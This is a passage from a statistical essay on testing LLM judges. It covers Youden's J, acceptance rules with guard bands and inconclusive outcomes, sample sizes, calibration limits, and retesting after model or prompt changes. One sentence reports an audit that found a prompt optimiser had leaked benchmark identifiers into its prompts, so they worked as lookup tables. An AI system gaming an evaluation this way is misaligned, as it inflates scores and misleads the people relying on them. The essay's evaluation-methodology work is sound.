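If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems, its leniency raises both pass rates and partly cancels in the difference:

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The fictional judge shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 4.9. The better system still comes first on average, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. A team would need about three and a half times as many judge-labelled items as human-labelled ones to detect an improvement from 54% to 64%.

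The multiplier is Youden's J, which was proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that when choosing a judge to compare systems, teams should use J or balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2 and so ranks judges identically. Unlike accuracy and kappa, neither depends on the base rate.

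In their simulations, three judges with random error rates ranked five systems. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the systems best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy. The judges differed more than real candidates usually do, because their error rates could take any value from 0 to 1.

J measures how much of a true gap remains in a judge's results, but it doesn't account for noise, which also affects how many outputs are needed to detect the gap. One of Collot and colleagues' own examples illustrates this weakness. Two judges look for a behaviour that occurs in 20% of outputs. Judge A detects 25% of the cases and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other outputs, for a J of 0.225. Judge B detects 20% of the cases and wrongly flags none, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. But A's false alarms add noise, so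 to detect a fall in the behaviour from 20% to 10%, a team would need about 50% more outputs with A than with B.

### High accuracy with a very low J

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly accuracy can mislead when most outputs are good. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

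Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would have a J of 0.21 and be about 91% accurate, slightly worse than one that approves everything. The six models' true rates of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%, and this judge would shrink the 8.9-point difference between the highest and lowest to 1.9 points.

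Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). At this base rate its accuracy would be only about 82%, so a team that chose by accuracy would reject it, even though its J of 0.37 means it would preserve nearly twice as much of any gap between systems.

Jain and colleagues also tried combining the judges. After they repaired missing and badly formatted outputs, a majority vote misestimated the share of valid feedback by up to 4.8 points for the six labelled models. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points. They reduced it further, to 1.2 points, by fitting each judge's sensitivity and specificity to human labels for five models and then using the pass-rate equation. This method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, and the small error suggests that this was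 nearly true on this task.

### Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking

The assumption is less safe when a judge favours its own outputs, or when one system's mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose that system A has a true pass rate of 54% and system B has 64%. The fictional judge has its usual sensitivity of 0.926 for both. Its specificity is 0.565 for A, whose bad answers look convincing, and 0.80 for B, whose bad answers are obvious:

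| | True pass rate | Specificity | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.54 | 0.565 | 0.70 |
| System B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The judge ranks the worse system first, and running it on more items would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Even a specificity of 0.70 for B would be enough to erase the 10-point gap from the judge's scores. A team that computes J from pooled labels can't detect this problem, because it comes from the difference in the judge's error rates on the two systems.

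Labeling outputs from both systems can reveal unequal error rates, but detecting them takes many labels. With 46 failing items per system, the difference between the two specificities has a standard error of about 0.10, so this check could easily miss a difference large enough to hide the gap between the systems. It is safer to label a random sample from each system and make a separate prediction-powered estimate for each, because the comparison then doesn't depend on equal error rates.

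## Testing a judge against a threshold with few labels

After choosing a threshold, a team has to decide how to allow for sampling error. The fictional judge was right on 76 of 100 items, but its true accuracy could easily be 0.70 or 0.80. Testing laboratories have the same problem when they certify that a product meets a specification, and their rules also work for judges.

### Accept, reject or inconclusive

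ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, describes three rules. Applied to a judge, they are:

- **Simple acceptance:** accept the judge if its estimated score reaches the threshold.
- **Guard band:** accept it only if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches the threshold.
- **Three outcomes:** accept it if the whole interval is above the threshold, reject it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise call the result inconclusive.

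ILAC's version of the third rule divides the middle into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". Eurachem, a network of European analytical laboratories, also added inconclusive results to the second edition of its guide.

For scores that are simple proportions, such as accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

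Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 standard errors, fails when p is near 0 or 1. If a judge catches 20 of 20 failing items, the textbook interval runs from 1 to 1, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for pass rates on 15 to 100 items.

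The three rules can disagree about the fictional judge:

| Requirement | Estimate | 95% interval | Simple acceptance | Guard band | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 0.80 | 0.926 | 0.82 to 0.97 | accept | accept | accept |
| Accuracy of 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.83 | accept | reject | inconclusive |
| Accuracy of 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.83 | reject | reject | inconclusive |
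| Specificity of 0.80 | 0.565 | 0.42 to 0.70 | reject | reject | reject |

The 100 labels are enough to show that the judge's specificity is too low, but not enough to tell whether its accuracy reaches 0.80. These intervals assume that the items are independent. If the labels were equivalent to only 45 independent ones, as in the earlier example with five criteria per document, the interval for accuracy would widen to 0.62–0.86.

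Simple acceptance is common for LLM judges. Han and colleagues, for example, compared only the estimated correlation with their limit of 0.80. ILAC also calls simple acceptance "shared risk", because a result exactly on the limit can leave a 50% chance that the true value is on the wrong side. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, explains in an appendix to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) why simple acceptance cannot be a valid decision rule on its own. Regulators often also limit the uncertainty of the measurement. A team can do the same by requiring a minimum number of labels.

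The choice between the rules depends on which mistake is worse. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to conformity testing, distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item from the producer's risk of rejecting a good one. A guard band can reduce either risk. For instance, police should issue a speeding ticket only if the reading leaves little doubt that the driver broke the limit. A judge that will block harmful replies needs a guard band against false acceptance, but simple acceptance may be enough for one that only sorts drafts. ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

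### How often a judge passes by luck

With 50 labels and an accuracy threshold of 0.80, simple acceptance requires 40 right verdicts. The guard-band rule requires 46. The chance of each outcome depends on the judge's true accuracy:

| True accuracy | Passes simple acceptance | Passes with a guard band | Inconclusive under the third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8% | under 1% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 26% | under 1% | 83% |
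| 0.80 | 58% | 2% | 95% |
| 0.85 | 88% | 11% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.95 | over 99% | 90% | 10% |

Simple acceptance accepts a judge with a true accuracy of 0.75 about a quarter of the time. The guard band prevents nearly all of these mistakes, but it also rejects a judge with a true accuracy of 0.90 more than half the time. Only more labels can reduce both risks. A judge with a true accuracy of 0.90 needs about 110 labels to have an 80% chance of passing with the guard band, and one with 0.85 needs about 470.

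The usual sample-size formula gives the number of items needed to estimate a score within a margin of error, which can be too few to test a judge against a threshold. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, correctly calculate that estimating a score of about 80% to within 5 points takes 246 items. But with 246 items, the guard-band rule requires an observed accuracy of about 0.85, so a judge whose true accuracy is 0.85 would pass only about half the time.

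### Tune on one set and test on another

Suppose a team tests a judge with a true accuracy of 0.75 on 50 items. Each time it fails, the team rewrites the prompt, which leaves the accuracy unchanged, and tests again on 50 new items. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes simple acceptance is 1 − 0.74^10, or 95%. The guard band reduces this risk, but a judge whose true accuracy is 0.80, exactly at the threshold, still has a 17% chance of passing it at least once in ten tries.

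If the team reuses the same 50 items, its tries are not independent, so the chance of a lucky pass is lower. The winning prompt may still score well partly because of peculiarities of those items. Tuning can involve far more than ten tries. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025), for instance, presents a search over prompts, models and temperatures. Even choosing one cut-off on the test data added 1.72 points to the balanced accuracy of do Rosario and Atef's cascade.

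The fictional team might be tempted to do the same. If it passed only items with a probability above 0.9, specificity on its 100 labels would rise from 0.565 to 40/46, or 0.87, while sensitivity would fall to 0.63. The new specificity would exceed 0.80, but the team would have found the cut-off by looking at those labels, so it would have to test the cut-off on new items.

The remedy is to tune on one set of labelled items and run the final test on another. Arawjo notes that LLM-judge tools rarely separate the two. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) did better, tuning the judge's prompt on 540 labelled items and keeping 108 others for a further check. The second set is small, though. For a pass/fail judge that is right 80% of the time, a 95% confidence interval from 108 items would be about 15 points wide.

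Automated tuning needs the same separation. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, describes an audit that found a prompt optimiser had leaked benchmark identifiers into its candidate prompts, which then worked as lookup tables.

### How many failing items a specificity test needs

To show that specificity exceeds 0.9 at the 5% significance level, a team needs at least 29 failing items, and with only 29 the judge must catch all of them. A judge with a specificity of exactly 0.9 would catch all 29 with probability 0.9^29 = 0.047, which is just below 5%. With 28 items the probability is 0.052, which is slightly too high.

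A larger test can allow mistakes:

| Failing items missed | Failing items needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

The fictional set has 46 failing items. A judge could miss only one of them and still meet the requirement, and the fictional judge missed 20.

This exact calculation is safer than the Wilson formula when the judge makes few or no mistakes. With a one-sided Wilson bound, a judge would pass after only 25 items without a mistake, but a judge with a specificity of exactly 0.9 would pass that test 7% of the time.

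If 90% of outputs deserve a pass, the team has to label about 290 random outputs to find 29 failing ones. A judge's true specificity also has to be well above 0.9 for it to have a good chance of passing the test. With a true specificity of 0.95, it would catch all 29 only 23% of the time, and with 0.99, 75% of the time. The team can improve these odds by labelling more failing items and allowing a few misses, but it has to fix the number of failing items and the number of allowed misses in advance.

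### Limits on calibration error

Simple acceptance works badly for ECE because ECE is biased upward. With 100 items in ten evenly filled bins, the noise floor is about 0.10, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would nearly always fail a limit of 0.05.

In a real example from Sun and colleagues, four open models stated their confidence on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. Their ordinary ECEs with 20 bins were 0.37, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07, so a limit of 0.05 would reject all four. But when Sun and colleagues computed confidence intervals from the debiased squared error, only the first model was significantly miscalibrated.

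They suggest that a provider whose interval includes zero can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. This is a weak basis for acceptance because collecting fewer labels widens the interval and makes it more likely to include zero. It is better to accept a judge only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. The fictional judge's interval for its typical gap runs from 0 to 0.15, so the result is inconclusive for a limit of 0.05 or 0.10.

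The variance formulas in the same paper give a rough idea of how many labels such a test needs. Let L be the limit on the typical (root-mean-square) gap, S the sum of [p(1 − p)]² over the bins, and v the average of p(1 − p) over the items. If all the gaps are about the same size, N has to satisfy

L² = 1.645 × √(2S/N² + 4vL²/N) + 0.84 × √(2S)/N

The first term provides 95% confidence in the upper bound, and the second gives a perfectly calibrated judge an 80% chance of passing. The results are approximate:

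| Limit on the typical gap | Labels, ten evenly filled bins | Labels, the fictional judge's five values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 160 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 360 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 1,400 | 920 |

A judge with some real miscalibration needs more labels to pass. With 100 labels, a team can rule out only severe miscalibration. A judge that passes also meets the same limit on ordinary ECE, because the root-mean-square gap is never smaller than the average gap for the same bins.

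### A locked test that ended as inconclusive

In Dooskin's study, a promising result did not repeat in a small test. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells a judge that predicts from screenshots which of two versions of a web page won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to different visitors. Gemini 3 Flash votes 16 to 20 times on each pair. The version of the judge being tested makes a prediction only if the votes are unanimous.

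On the data used to develop this rule, the judge made a call on 27.8% of tests, with a kappa of 0.349 against the real winners (95% interval 0.044 to 0.618). The company then wrote a plan for testing the judge on 109 other A/B tests, fixing the unanimity rule, the statistical method and the possible verdicts in advance. Simulations showed that the test would need about 140 unanimous calls to have at least 80% power to detect a true kappa of 0.30, but the company expected only 33. It therefore ruled out "confirmed" as a verdict and committed to reporting a negative result as inconclusive.

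The judge made 33 calls and got 25 right (75.8%), but always predicting a win for the new version would have gotten 31 right (93.9%). The judge picked the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the old version won. Its kappa was −0.100, with an interval from −0.200 to 0.000. Following the plan, Dooskin reported the result as inconclusive.

"Inconclusive" is the right verdict because the sample contains only two old-version winners. The interval's upper limit of 0.000 seems to rule out any positive kappa, which would justify a rejection, but it reflects the lack of old-version winners more than the judge's ability. Dooskin computed the interval with the bootstrap. The judge never correctly picked the old version, so no bootstrap sample could contain such a success, and every sample had a kappa of zero or less.

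Kappa has no Wilson interval, and Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap to large-sample formulas for it. Arawjo found in simulations that bootstrap intervals for average scores were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items, though the simulations did not cover kappa. A report of kappa from a small test should therefore always include the full 2 by 2 table.

The 109 tests were also not entirely new, because an earlier version of the judge had scored about 103 of them once. The two versions made the same call on all 31 tests where their runs could be compared. The company is also evaluating its own product, although bias in its favour is less of a concern because it published a negative result. At the observed rate of calls, getting 140 unanimous calls would take about 460 A/B tests. The company's next planned test has about 300, so it would probably also fall short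 under the same rule.

### After an inconclusive result

A team can collect more labels, but checking the result after every batch gives the judge several chances to pass by luck. If a judge exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing a single guard-band test, checking after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first pass raises that chance to about 7%. The team should fix the final sample size in advance or use a stricter limit at each check.

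The judge can also supplement human ratings instead of replacing them, as in prediction-powered estimation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how many LLM and human ratings this design needs to reach a target statistical power, and recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of items where the LLM's ratings predict them poorly.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that this is worthwhile when the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. At 0.4, adding the judge makes each human label worth about one and a half human labels alone. The fictional judge falls between these thresholds, with 0.29 for its verdicts and 0.39 for its probabilities.

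Arawjo recommends correcting the scores of accepted judges this way too. In simulations with five-point ratings, significance tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most metrics. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant. With pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the false positives but did not eliminate them.

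### When a change requires a new test

A test result applies only to the model, prompt and settings tested. A newer or larger model may not pass. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax M2 on three sets of response pairs. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On one data set, the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.769, slightly lower than the 0.779 scored by the model with 1.7 billion.

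Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one version gets right. Suppose the fictional team switches models, and on the same 100 items the new judge corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes but makes 5 new ones. Accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.83. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur 14% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The new judge's interval, 0.74 to 0.89, still includes the threshold of 0.80.

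Showing that two judges are equally good requires the whole interval for the difference between them to lie within a margin chosen in advance. A non-significant difference is not enough. Dooskin compared Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash this way on 159 A/B tests. The difference in kappa was −0.037, with an interval from −0.152 to 0.076, inside the chosen margin of ±0.20. However, Flash's kappa was only 0.214, so a judge with a kappa barely above zero could still be within that margin.

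Changing a judge's prompt can matter as much as changing its model. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a system's answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples in the judge's prompt. With mostly "yes" examples, the system's measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one video-question benchmark and 15.6 on another, but the judge's agreement with people did not improve. Mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect, though the experiment included only one such set per benchmark.

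A team should therefore retest after any change to the model, prompt, examples, rubric, sampling settings or the code that reads the verdict. It also needs a new test if the judge will evaluate a different kind of output. The easiest first check is to rerun the judge on the old labelled items and count the changed verdicts. Some will change by chance, so Rudd and colleagues suggest running an evaluation about ten times on fixed inputs to measure the normal variation. They warn that this variation can depend on the time of day, because heavy traffic may change how a system processes requests.

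If no verdicts change on 100 items, up to 3% could still change on new ones. The probabilities may have changed even if the verdicts haven't, so the team should recompute ECE and the Brier score. If more verdicts change than usual, or if the team used the old items to choose the new version, it should run the acceptance test again on newly labelled items. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a team that cannot fix the exact version should repeat the first check on a schedule.
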